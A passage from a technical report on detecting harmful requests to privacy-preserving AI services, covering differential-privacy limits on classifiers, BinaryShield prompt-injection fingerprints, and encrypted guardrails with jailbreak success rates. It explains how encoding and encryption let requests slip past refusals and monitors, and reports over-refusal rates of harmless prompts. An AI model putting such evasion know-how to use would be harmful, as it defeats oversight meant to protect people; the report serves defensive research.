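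Li and colleagues also found that harmful replies fell from 40.3% to 14.3% when Llama 3 8B wrote out the request in plain English before answering. The plain wording apparently triggered the model's existing refusals. In a private system, writing out the request would defeat the purpose of the encoding, since the host could read it in the model's output.

### The cost of a separate key for each client

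Safety training on encoded text is harder when every client has its own key. AlienLM already needs a separate training run for each secret vocabulary. Kim and Kang report that a run for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 12 hours on four A100 graphics processors, or costs a few hundred dollars through a commercial retraining service. Creating the vocabulary takes less than 20 minutes. Li and colleagues paid about $300 for their GPT-4.1 mini run.

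At those rates, 1,000 clients with separate keys would need about 48,000 processor-hours, or roughly $300,000 in retraining fees. Adding refusals to runs that are needed anyway might cost little extra. The larger expense comes later, because a new key, a new version of the model or a change in the safety rules would each require another run. Each retrained model would also need its own safety test, since good results with one key don't guarantee them with another.

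Training on many keys at once might produce refusals that carry over to new keys. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* found that probes trained on more families of encoding worked better on unfamiliar encodings. Wolf and colleagues' training on token splits also protected against random spelling changes, which the model had not seen in training. Changing eight characters per prompt raised the original model's unsafe rate from zero to 19.5%, while the rates for two trained versions stayed at or below 1.0%. But nobody appears to have tested whether refusals learned under one set of secret vocabularies carry over to another.

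Somebody also has to encode the safety examples. If the host supplies them in plain text and the client returns them encoded, the host can compare the two versions and work out much of the key. If the client chooses the examples itself, the key stays secret, but the host can't check them. The host also can't run the four-cell test alone, because it needs the client to encode the prompts and decode the replies. Safety training and testing therefore both depend on the client's honesty, since a client that wanted ransomware could leave out the refusals and still report a good result.

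## How much a classifier can learn from transformed vectors

If the model can't be relied on to refuse harmful encoded requests and the host can't read them, the host could still train its own classifier on the vectors it receives. The classifier could work without recovering any words, as long as vectors from harmful requests differed, on the whole, from those of harmless ones. Privacy transforms are designed to shrink such differences, and for some transforms there is a mathematical limit on how well any classifier can do.

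### A limit that applies to every classifier

The limit comes from local differential privacy, a formal guarantee for systems that add noise on the user's side. Zheng (2025), in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. Suppose the client passes a prompt x through a random mechanism M and sends the host the output. The mechanism satisfies the guarantee if, for any two prompts x₁ and x₂ and any output z,

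Pr[M(x₁) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x₂) = z].

When ε is small, every output is almost as likely for one prompt as for any other.

A classifier divides the possible outputs into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. Let x₁ be the request for ransomware and x₂ the request for a ransomware detector. Adding up the inequality over all the outputs that raise an alarm shows that an alarm is at most e^ε times as likely for x₁ as for x₂. The same is true of every other pair of harmful and harmless prompts, so it is also true on average:

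detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate.

The same reasoning applied to the outputs that raise no alarm gives another limit, which matters when ε is large:

detection rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate).

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) credits the result to Wasserman and Zhou and uses it to interpret the privacy of the 2020 US census. The table applies the result to screening, and its last column assumes that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful.

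| ε for the whole prompt | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives | Highest possible share of correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 4.5 | 90% | 0.9% |

A detector therefore cannot catch 90% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 1% if ε is below 4.5. No alarm threshold can raise the share of correct alarms above the value in the last column, whereas a host that reads plain text can increase that share by raising its threshold. For half of the alarms to be correct, e^ε would have to be at least 9,999, which requires an ε of about 9.2.

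More training data or a larger model can't overcome the limit, and neither can a second classifier that checks the first one's alarms, because both classifiers would work from the same output. The host's detection rate may also fall well below the limit because, as Kifer and colleagues point out, the highest detection rates are possible only if the mechanism uses its whole privacy budget to reveal the fact in question.

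The limit also applies to the language model answering the prompt. If the model rarely answers a question about tax with a bread recipe, then with an ε of 1 it can give that recipe at most 2.7 times as often to someone who asks for it. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, argue that local differential privacy requires any two inputs to look alike, which makes it doubtful that the data will still be useful. A private chatbot that gives useful answers must therefore offer a weaker guarantee than this.

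### Protecting tokens but not the whole prompt

Many systems weaken the guarantee by applying it to each token separately. Mattern and colleagues show that if each of n tokens has its own guarantee of ε, the whole prompt has a weaker guarantee of nε. For a 50-token prompt with an ε of 1 per token, the total is 50, and e^50 is so large that the guarantee no longer limits detection. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025), an ε of 1 per word adds up to about 208 for a review of average length.

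Other systems scale the guarantee with the distance between embeddings, which can make ε look smaller without adding protection. The distance between two prompts is usually the sum of the distances between their corresponding tokens, so it tends to grow with prompt length, just as nε does. Mattern and colleagues describe the growth as hidden in the distance.

The total matters less when two prompts share most of their words. Suppose one person asks for a program that *spreads* ransomware and another asks, in otherwise identical words, for a program that *detects* ransomware. Each shared token is equally likely to produce a given vector in both prompts, so only the differing token helps a classifier tell them apart. With an ε of 1 per token, a classifier that flagged 1% of the second request's possible outputs could flag at most 2.7% of the first's. But if the classifier has to distinguish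 the ransomware request from a 50-token question about gardening, nearly every token differs and there is effectively no limit.

Token-level privacy can therefore leave the host with the equivalent of a partly reconstructed prompt. The host can detect that the request is about ransomware, but not what the person wants to do with it. Real requests usually differ in more than one word, which helps the host tell them apart. With ten differing words, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000.

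Experiments on recovering prompts also show that some words are easier to recover than others, but the easier words do not always reveal the topic. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes a trained defence that makes sensitive tokens, such as the names of drugs and illnesses, much harder to recover, while common tokens remain about as easy as before. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports a similar split for noise added to individual characters. Attackers reconstructed personal details about as rarely as random words, but recovered ordinary words far more often.

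If "ransomware" counted as a rare technical term, a system like these might hide it and leave "detects" readable. The host would then know only that someone wanted a program that detects something. Hiding either word can make a screening tool's verdict unreliable.

Word-level noise protects users imperfectly too. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a mechanism that replaces a medication's name with that of a similar drug. The surrounding text may still reveal what the person was trying to hide. That context could also help a classifier recognize a harmful request.

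Mattern and colleagues note that a mechanism that works word by word produces an output of the same length as its input, so its published ε offers no formal guarantee between prompts of different lengths. The client would have to pad the two ransomware requests to the same length before any of the limits above applied.

A very large ε also doesn't show that detection is easy, because it may overstate how much the mechanism reveals. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) examines the ε of 19.61 published for the 2020 US census. Taken alone, that figure would allow almost perfect detection at a 1% false-positive rate. But it loosely summarises the census's original guarantee, which is as strict at that rate as an ε of 4.25 and so caps detection at about 70%. For the same reason, a host can't conclude from a prompt's total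 ε of 50 or 200 that a classifier will work, and has to measure the classifier's performance.

### How noise hides one word but not a topic

A simple model with Gaussian noise shows how much a classifier might detect. Suppose a probe gives each prompt a score, and that without noise every harmful prompt would score δ higher than every harmless one. The client's noise then adds a random amount with standard deviation σ to each score. If you pick one harmful and one harmless prompt, the difference between their scores averages δ and has a standard deviation of σ√2, because both scores are noisy. The probability that the harmful prompt scores higher, which is the AUC, is therefore

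AUC = Φ(δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The detection rate at a chosen false-positive rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + δ/σ), a formula that Terada and colleagues give for Gaussian noise in general.

| δ/σ | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
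| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

A classifier with an AUC of 0.92 would miss 63% of harmful requests even at a false-positive rate too high for most hosts. Studies of classifiers on encoded prompts often report only AUC or accuracy, which can make a weak detector look usable.

A classifier can combine signals from several words. If n words each shift the score by δ and have independent noise, the best classifier has a combined signal of √n × δ/σ. One word with a δ/σ of 0.5 gives an AUC of 0.64. Sixteen such words give a combined signal of 2 and an AUC of 0.92. A long prompt about ransomware may contain sixteen words that indicate its subject and only one that reveals its purpose. The noise would then make the purpose much harder to detect than the subject, even though it is applied to every word in the same way.

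Noise can also interfere with a classifier much less than its length suggests. If noise with a standard deviation of σ is added to each number in a vector of 5,120 numbers, its total length is about 72σ. If the vectors for two requests are 2σ apart, the noise is about 36 times as long as the difference between them. But only the part of the noise along the line between the two vectors affects how well a classifier can tell them apart, and that part has a standard deviation of σ. The classifier would distinguish the two requests with an AUC of 0.92.

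The model treats all harmful prompts as equally harmful, but real ones vary. In Zheng's example, the prompt is a single number between 0 and 1, and the client adds Laplace noise. If the prompt is a distance m from the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, the noise leaves the answer unchanged with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−εm). With an ε of 10, this lower bound is 95% for a clear-cut case with an m of 0.3, but only 39% for a borderline one with an m of 0.05. Noise is therefore most likely to change the classifier's answers on borderline requests, which are common in security.

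### What the host needs to train a classifier

The host first needs labelled examples transformed in the same way as its customers' prompts. This is easy if the transform is public, because the host can collect harmful and harmless prompts in plain text, transform them and train on the results. It can also add new noise to each example so that the classifier learns to tolerate the noise.

Training a classifier is harder if each client has a secret key. As with safety training on encoded text, the host must either supply the examples, which lets it work out the key, or trust examples from the client, who could label requests for ransomware as harmless. Each key would also need its own labelled set, and few clients could supply anything close to the million or so passages that Alfano and colleagues used for a single plain-text probe.

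How much a classifier can learn also depends on whether the transform adds fresh noise to every prompt or stays the same, like the one by Nguyen and colleagues. One classifier could serve every client of a fresh-noise system, but the limits above would apply to its accuracy. More training would help it find the best dividing line between harmful and harmless vectors but couldn't remove the noise from a new prompt.

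If a client's secret vocabulary is fixed, a classifier trained for that client might be nearly as accurate as one trained on plain text, because it can learn the consistent alterations. The classifier would be useless for any other client and would stop working when the client changed the key. Reusing a key makes training easier, but it also tends to make the prompts less private because a curious host can work out the key more easily.

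Finally, the host has to update the classifier as new kinds of abuse appear. If it can read the prompts, it can search its logs for harmful requests the classifier missed, label them and retrain. It can't identify those requests from vectors alone. It could learn of a new kind of abuse from a security report, write examples and transform them, but it wouldn't know whether they resembled its customers' requests.

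Detectors need such updates even without any privacy transform. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, trained detectors on ordinary embeddings of 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. Each embedding was a single vector representing a whole prompt. The table shows their best detector's results on three test sets.

| Test set | Jailbreaks missed | False-positive rate |
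|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the original collection | 21.9% | 0.92% |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.42% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.24% |

The detector missed about four in five jailbreaks in ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It did much better on JailbreakHub, probably because that dataset comes from the same research as most of the training data. A host that couldn't read its customers' prompts couldn't easily tell which dataset its own traffic resembled.

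### Classifiers tested on altered text

No published study appears to have trained a malware-request classifier on the output of one of these transforms. Research on other classification tasks shows that some signals survive noise well.

*Ask in the Crowd* (2026) tests a system that adds noise to each token's embedding and then replaces the token with the nearest one in the vocabulary. With a target ε of 3, a classifier was right 90.6% of the time about whether a film review was positive and 91.3% of the time about whether a sentence answered a question. Each figure comes from a single draw of the noise. Accuracy varies considerably between methods. In *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025), a classifier scored about 90.5% in both tasks on the original text, 81% to 84% with the best method of replacing words, and 72% to 77% with two older methods.

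These tasks are easier than screening for misuse. A film review usually contains several words that reveal the writer's opinion, so the classifier doesn't need all of them. The test sets contain similar numbers of each answer. An error rate of 10% is acceptable on these tasks, but a host that made mistakes on 10% of harmless prompts would block too many customers.

Hate speech is a closer comparison. In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) altered Reddit and Twitter comments with various privacy methods and retrained a detector for each. The table shows results for the 25 most active Reddit users and the 10 most active Twitter users in their data. SanText replaces each word with a random one, favouring words with similar meanings. AgnoSpeech, the team's own method, removes personal details and many of the words that contribute least to detecting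 hate speech, then restores some of those words at random to keep the text readable. Author identification is the accuracy of a probe that predicts the writer from the detector's internal vectors.

| Text given to the detector | Reddit: hate speech | Reddit: author identification | Twitter: hate speech | Twitter: author identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0% | 39.8% | 91.0% | 88.2% |
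| SanText, ε = 0.5 per word | 69.7% | 8.7% | 69.7% | 46.6% |
| SanText, ε = 1 per word | 77.6% | 11.8% | 69.7% | 49.4% |
| AgnoSpeech (more thorough version) | 89.3% | 22.7% | 85.6% | 75.1% |

About 30% of the Twitter comments counted as hate speech, so a detector that labeled every comment "not hateful" would score about 70%. SanText therefore left the Twitter detector with essentially no ability to identify hate speech. The Reddit detector kept some ability at the higher ε. The Reddit labels came from a keyword search, so replacing a single keyword could remove all the evidence, which may partly explain the damage. The Reddit test set has only about 230 comments, so differences of a few points mean little.

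AgnoSpeech preserved detection much better because it keeps the words that matter for one chosen purpose and discards many of the others. But its privacy is weaker, and the probe still identified the writer of 75.1% of the Twitter comments.

A similar method for malware would have to keep the words that distinguish an attack from a defence, and these can be ordinary verbs whose meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. It would also run on the client, where a malicious user could change which words it kept.

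### Matching known attacks with BinaryShield

Microsoft researchers use noisy vectors for a more practical purpose, recognising attacks that someone has already caught. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) considers a company that runs several AI services under separate privacy rules. If one service catches a prompt injection, meaning text written to override a model's instructions, the rules may prevent it from sending the prompt to the others. BinaryShield lets it send a fingerprint instead. The researchers count jailbreaks as prompt injections.

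The service that caught the attack creates the fingerprint in four steps:

- It redacts personal details and puts labels in their place, so that a customer's name becomes "[PERSON]".
- An embedding model converts the redacted prompt into a single vector, which has 768 numbers in the main tests. Prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
- It reduces each number to one bit, which is 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise.
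- It randomises the bits, keeping each one with probability e^α / (e^α + 1) and flipping it otherwise. The number α is the privacy parameter for a single bit.

The other services fingerprint their own stored prompts in the same way. They then count how many bits of each fingerprint differ from the attack's fingerprint, and treat a small enough difference as a match. Each service reports only its number of matches.

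The method works because the flips are independent and there are many bits. With an α of 2, the last step flips about 12% of the bits. Two separately randomised fingerprints of the same prompt would differ in about 161 of 768 bits on average, compared with about 384 for two random fingerprints, and fingerprints of paraphrases fall in between.

Gill and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase known attacks and tested whether BinaryShield could match each paraphrase to its original. At α = 2, its F1 score was 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprint based on wording. BinaryShield's F1 fell to 0.90 at α = 1.5 and to 0.65 at α = 0.25, a setting that flips almost 44% of the bits.

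In a more realistic test, the team mixed the attacks with ordinary chatbot conversations, for a total of 50,000 entries, and searched for the counterpart of each one.

| α | Bits flipped | Correct match ranked first | Correct match in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0% | Not reported |
| 0.75 | 32% | 14.2% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 44.1% | 64.9% |
| 1.25 | 22% | 62.4% | 82.8% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 72.6% | 89.9% |
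| Original vectors, no privacy | None | 86.0% | 96.6% |

With an α of 2 and 100,000 entries, the correct match came first 79.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original vectors. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points as the collection grew from 10,000 entries to 100,000. Searching the larger collection for 968 attacks took 0.38 seconds by comparing bits and 14.5 seconds using the original vectors.

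Privacy is harder to judge. Since α covers one bit, a whole 768-bit fingerprint with α = 1 has a guarantee of ε = 768, which puts no meaningful limit on what the fingerprint could reveal. The team relies partly on the difficulty of turning bits back into text, but it did not try to reconstruct the prompts.

BinaryShield could also produce many false matches when searching a large collection. The paraphrase test used equal numbers of attack pairs and pairs of unrelated harmless prompts. The precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.95 (an F1 score of 0.94) imply that BinaryShield wrongly matched about 8% of the harmless pairs. At that rate, comparing one attack with 100,000 harmless entries would produce about 8,000 false matches. A service would need a much stricter threshold or would have to look only at the few closest entries. The search test ranks entries but doesn't measure how often a search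 finds a false match when the attack has no counterpart in the collection.

### Why recognising an attack is easier than judging intent

BinaryShield starts with a prompt that another system has already judged harmful in plain text, and only has to determine whether a new prompt is similar. Attackers often reuse and reword the same jailbreak, so similarity is useful evidence. But if someone asks for ransomware in their own words, the request may not resemble any prompt already judged harmful.

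Similarity can also mislead, because embedding models place prompts on the same subject close together. A request for a ransomware detector could have a fingerprint close to that of a known request for ransomware. The tests don't measure how often this would happen, because the harmless pairs contained unrelated prompts. A fairer test for a host that screens for malware would compare each attack with defensive requests on the same subject.

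Matching can be less precise than training a classifier, even without added noise. Galinkin and Sablotny tried both on their own test data. Their best matching method, which gives each prompt the label of its nearest known example, missed 12.0% of jailbreaks, while their best trained detector missed 21.9%. But the matching method flagged 3.1% of harmless prompts, more than three times the trained detector's rate.

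The phishing detector in *CyberCane* (2026) also compares new messages with known attacks, but it is more selective about what it removes. It masks names, phone numbers and account numbers before sending any email text to an outside service. It keeps web addresses, sender domains and brand names because they often reveal phishing. The outside service can still read the rest of the message, so this method offers much less privacy than a fingerprint, but the detector loses little of the evidence it needs.

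### Revealing only the verdict

*CyberCane* and AgnoSpeech show that detection depends on which facts a system reveals, as well as how much it reveals. This is also true when ε measures how much is revealed. Suppose a component the host trusts could read the prompt, decide whether it was harmful and send the host only that verdict, as a single bit randomised in the same way as BinaryShield's. With an ε of 4.5, the host would receive the component's actual verdict 98.9% of the time. If those verdicts were always right, the host would detect 98.9% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, and would learn nothing else about the prompt. BinaryShield's total ε of 768 is far larger because its output describes the prompt's general meaning.

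Even very noisy verdicts could expose persistent abuse. With an ε of 1, the host would receive the true answer only 73% of the time, so one alarm would mean little. But a customer who made 50 harmless requests would trigger about 13 alarms on average, while one who made 50 harmful requests would trigger about 37. The host could tell these customers apart almost perfectly, but it would have no realistic chance of noticing a customer who made one harmful request among 49 harmless ones.

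The host could also receive the verdict without noise, or the verdict could stay encrypted and block the reply without the host learning it. All of these options need a reliable classifier that can work on the prompt's actual content where the host can't see it.

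## Running the safety check on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a host run a classifier on the content of a prompt without seeing the prompt or the verdict. The host can still enforce the verdict by building it into the calculation that produces the reply. The level of protection depends on how accurate the classifier remains under encryption and how well screening works when nobody at the host knows the results.

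### Arithmetic on ciphertext

Encrypted language models usually use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. Without the key, the host can add two ciphertexts, multiply them, or shift the numbers to new positions. When the client decrypts the result, it gets almost exactly what the same steps would have produced on the original numbers. The small difference comes from random error that is part of the encryption.

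A linear probe suits this kind of arithmetic. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, h = (0.6, −0.2), and the probe has weights w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5. The host knows w and b because it trained the probe, but it holds h only as ciphertext. It multiplies each encrypted number by its weight, adds the products and then adds b. The result is an encryption of 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5, which the host can't tell apart from an encryption of any other number.

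The host can train the probe on ordinary text because the encrypted model computes nearly the same hidden states as the normal one. One probe therefore works for every client, whatever their key, and clients don't need to supply labelled examples. Secret relabelling and rotation offer neither advantage.

The check is slow mainly because it multiplies many times in a row. Each multiplication uses up one of a ciphertext's "levels", and when none are left, the host has to restore them with a slow operation called bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system with 13 usable levels after each bootstrap. One bootstrap takes 368.4 milliseconds on an H100 processor, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

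### Replacing comparisons with polynomials

Language models also use division, square roots and exponentials, and a guardrail has to compare its score with a threshold. CKKS can't do any of these directly, so designers approximate each one over a chosen range of inputs with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications.

A wider range or a smaller permitted error requires a higher-degree polynomial, which uses more levels. Under a standard bound that Fan and colleagues use, doubling the range roughly doubles the degree needed. They set their ranges using ordinary text and add safety margins, because a polynomial can be very inaccurate outside the range it was fitted to. Jailbreak prompts can look very different from ordinary text, so a host would be wise to include some when setting the ranges.

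Comparing a score with a threshold is especially awkward. The sign function equals 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and no polynomial can reproduce that sudden jump at zero. Applying a simple polynomial repeatedly gets close, however. One example is

f(x) = (3x − x³) / 2.

Over four rounds, a starting value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999, while 0.05 reaches only 0.25. A score close to the threshold therefore needs many more rounds to produce a clear verdict than one far from it.

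The host can't read the encrypted verdict it computes, so it can't follow an instruction such as "if the request is harmful, refuse". It has to calculate both outcomes and combine them arithmetically.

Kanpak and Unat's server picks each token of a reply in a similar way. It computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the chosen token's embedding, which the model needs for its next step. The server has to process the whole vocabulary every time, since skipping any entries would require information about the choice.

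### How HE-Guardrail blocks a reply

HE-Guardrail, the system by Min and colleagues, uses the same kind of arithmetic to choose between the model's reply and a refusal:

1. The client encrypts the prompt and sends it to the server.
2. The server runs the model and a guardrail on the ciphertext. The guardrail produces an encrypted score p, and a score above a threshold δ means that the prompt seems safe.
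3. The server approximates the sign of p − δ and converts it to a gate, g = (1 + sign) / 2. The gate is close to 1 if the prompt seems safe and close to 0 if it seems harmful.
4. For each position in the reply, the server computes Z = gY + (1 − g)R + noise. Y represents the model's token and R the corresponding token of a stock refusal.
5. The client decrypts Z and takes the token with the largest value.

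When g is 1, the R term disappears and the client gets the model's reply. When g is 0, the Y term disappears and the client gets "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The server pads the refusal with end markers so that it takes up as many positions as a full reply.

Min and colleagues compute the sign by applying three polynomials in turn, of degrees 15, 27 and 29. Together they are equivalent to a single polynomial of degree 11,745. Evaluating them takes at least 14 successive multiplications, and the ciphertexts in this system allow 17 between bootstraps.

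If the guardrail flags a request for ransomware, the model still generates its whole reply in encrypted form, because the server can't detect the flag and stop early. The guardrail changes only what the client receives. Unlike a prompt check on plain text, it therefore saves the host no computing time when it blocks a request.

### Why the output needs noise

Because the sign is approximate, g may be 0.01 instead of exactly 0 for a blocked request. Min and colleagues show the consequence with a four-token vocabulary where the model chose token 1 but the refusal requires token 4.

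| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice, Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal, R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01Y + 0.99R | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Random noise | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Output with noise, Z | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

Without noise, an honest client would take token 4 and display the refusal. A malicious client would notice that token 1's entry isn't zero either and conclude that the model had chosen token 1. The same leak at every position would reveal the whole suppressed reply. With noise, token 4 still has the largest value, but the next largest belongs to token 3, so token 1's leftover 0.01 no longer identifies it as the model's choice.

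The server draws new noise for each output and multiplies it by 1 − g. This adds noise at nearly full strength to blocked replies and almost none to allowed ones, so honest users' answers stay intact.

The noise can hide a small leftover, but it is too small to help when g isn't close to 0 or 1. If a score fell so close to the threshold that g was 0.5, both tokens would reach the client at about half strength, and the noise would hide neither. Steep polynomials make such cases rare. Min and colleagues tested whether the system made the right decisions, but they did not report trying to recover suppressed replies, so only reasoning and this small example support the claim that the noise hides them.

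### What the three guardrails examine

A guardrail that uses hidden states normally needs access to the model's inner workings, which outside developers rarely have. Min and colleagues point out that the server has this access here because it runs the model and already holds the hidden states as ciphertext. Two of their three guardrails use the model's internal signals, and the third checks the prompt. They left out classifiers that check the reply because these would slow down an already slow system.

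Llama Guard 3 is a separate model with 8 billion parameters that reads the prompt together with instructions for judging it. It normally writes "safe" or "unsafe". The encrypted version instead compares the scores the model gives those two words.

JBShield checks a prompt using the hidden state of its last token after the model's final layer. The server computes two directions in advance from plain text example prompts, one that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and one that separates jailbreaks from ordinary harmful requests. JBShield then measures how far the new prompt's hidden state lies along each direction, and blocks the prompt only if it looks both harmful and like a jailbreak. A plainly worded request for ransomware could therefore pass the check by design, and the model itself would have to refuse it.

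GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a particular reply more likely. The server pairs the prompt with a fixed reply that agrees to help, then computes the gradients. For harmful prompts, the gradients of certain weights tend to point in similar directions. GradSafe blocks a prompt if its gradients are, on average, close enough to those directions. This requires an encrypted calculation that runs backwards through the model, but it takes much less computation than encrypted training because the weights never change and can stay unencrypted.

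### How well the encrypted guardrails worked

The team protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct, running the model on one NVIDIA H200 processor and the guardrail on another. They ran 2,215 attack prompts or conversations from six collections and 1,805 harmless prompts. Replies could be up to 200 tokens long, and a separate classifier judged whether each one was harmful.

The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as their plain-text versions 99.7% of the time. The table shows their results, with the attack success and pass rates averaged over the six collections.

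| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Pass rate | False-positive rate | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 7.1% | 38.7% | 1.83% | About 140 GiB |
| JBShield | 11.0% | 77.0% | 0.06% | About 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 10.8% | 62.3% | 0.17% | About 110 GiB |

Encryption barely changed the decisions, so the weak protection comes from the guardrails themselves. JBShield and GradSafe blocked many attacks, but nearly all of these would have failed anyway. The next table converts the published percentages into the number of attacks of each kind that produced a harmful reply.

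| Kind of attack | Attempts | No guardrail | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 1,000 | 143 | 96 | 143 | 142 |
| Automatically optimised prompts | 200 | 15 | 2 | 15 | 14 |
| Disguised or indirect requests | 415 | 41 | 32 | 41 | 41 |
| Conversations over several turns | 600 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| Total | 2,215 | 297 | 227 | 297 | 294 |

JBShield blocked about 190 attacks but prevented no harmful replies. GradSafe blocked about 600 and prevented three harmful replies. Llama Guard prevented 70, a little under a quarter of the total, but stopped only one of the 98 successful multi-turn attacks.

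The low false-positive rates of JBShield and GradSafe are less impressive because a guardrail that rarely blocks anything also rarely blocks harmless prompts. Llama Guard refused 22 of 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they tend to provoke unnecessary refusals. The tests didn't compare attack requests with defensive ones on the same subject, so they don't show how often Llama Guard would refuse someone building a ransomware detector.

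A disagreement rate of 0.3% is small compared with the guardrails' other errors, but it could matter in a large service. Anthropic's best system refuses about 0.05% of real traffic, so even a few extra false alarms per thousand requests would multiply its refusals. JBShield's single false alarm among 1,805 harmless prompts suggests that encryption rarely causes this kind of error, though measuring a rate as low as 0.05% would require a much larger test.

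A host that wants better protection should therefore start with a better guardrail. The linear probe in Anthropic's system seems a good candidate because it needs little more than additions and multiplications. Google's preferred probe for Gemini would take more computation to run on encrypted data because it picks the highest score from many windows of text, and each comparison requires another approximation of the sign function. Nobody appears to have tested either kind of probe on encrypted cyberattack requests.

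### What the check costs

None of the guardrails delayed the finished reply in these tests. Generating 200 encrypted tokens takes so long that the guardrail, running on the second processor, always finished first. However, Min and colleagues measured the time until the server released the whole reply. A service that sends each token as soon as it is ready would have to hold the first token until the gate was available.

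The check still uses resources even though it adds no delay. Llama Guard takes up almost all the memory of a second H200 if it runs separately. The team found a way to run it alongside the main model in the same ciphertexts, which needs no extra memory but halves the number of requests the server can handle at once, from sixteen to eight. JBShield is much lighter because it reuses a hidden state that the model has already computed.

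With encrypted data, running a lightweight classifier before a more compute-intensive one also no longer saves compute. The host can't tell which requests the first classifier has flagged, so it would have to run both on every request. It could still combine the two scores to get a more accurate verdict.

### What a hidden verdict can't do

In an ordinary service, a sudden rise in refusals might reveal an organised attack or a faulty update that is blocking honest customers. A host that can't count its refusals would miss both unless customers complained.

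The host also has no grounds for suspending an account. Someone whose request for ransomware is refused can try again, and the host can't distinguish the new attempt from an honest customer's next question. Repeated attempts can succeed even against a model that usually resists, as Alfano and colleagues' attacks on Beam showed. The host can still see accounts and traffic, so it could limit how many requests each account makes, but that would restrict honest heavy users just as much.

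Nobody at the host can review a doubtful case either. If the system wrongly refused the person building a ransomware detector, that person could send the host the prompt in plain text and ask for a correction. A criminal whose request got through would have no reason to report it. The host would hear about some of its false alarms but almost none of its misses, and this feedback would tend to make its guardrail more permissive over time.

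The host also can't search its traffic for new kinds of abuse, as would be the case with a classifier trained on transformed vectors. Min and colleagues suggest designing guardrails that work on encrypted conversation histories. These might catch more attacks that develop over several turns, but the host still wouldn't see what the attacks looked like.

The client could decrypt the verdict and report it to the server, but a malicious client could lie, a problem the next section takes up. Reporting also poses a risk to honest clients, because CKKS results contain small errors, and known attacks can use decrypted results to work out the secret key. Kanpak and Unat's security argument relies on the client never returning any decrypted result to the server. A verdict rounded to a single bit would reveal far less than a full list of numbers, but their argument would no longer apply, so the designer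 would have to show separately that reporting was safe.

In principle, the host could also suspend a client without knowing it, though none of the systems described here does this. The server would add up the client's encrypted verdicts and withhold further answers once the total passed a limit, which needs only more additions and another approximate comparison. But false alarms would add up too. At Llama Guard's false-positive rate of 1.83%, a client who made 1,000 harmless requests could expect about 18 refusals, so the limit would have to depend on the share of requests refused instead of the total. The host also couldn't see the evidence against a client who was wrongly suspended.

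### How fast encrypted inference is now

Speed remains the main practical barrier. The May 2026 survey *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues) estimated that encrypted inference was roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, and found it "operationally impractical" for many uses in which a person waits for the answer.

Only 20% of the implementations in their survey ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. The others retrained the model, replaced parts of it or left some of the prompt unencrypted. Retraining can weaken refusal, so a host can't assume that a model adapted for encryption still refuses the requests the original refused.

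Published speeds are hard to compare because research teams time different things. *Cerium* (2025) presents a system that spreads the work over several graphics processors, and its figure covers only prompt processing. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) timed the generation of new tokens. Their system stores encrypted intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each step processes only the latest one. Kanpak and Unat point out that that server doesn't choose the tokens itself. Their own server does, but they ran it on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with only about 124 million parameters.

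In late November 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0, a public preview of an encrypted chatbot that is far faster than these research systems. Belfort's own figure is the last entry in the table.

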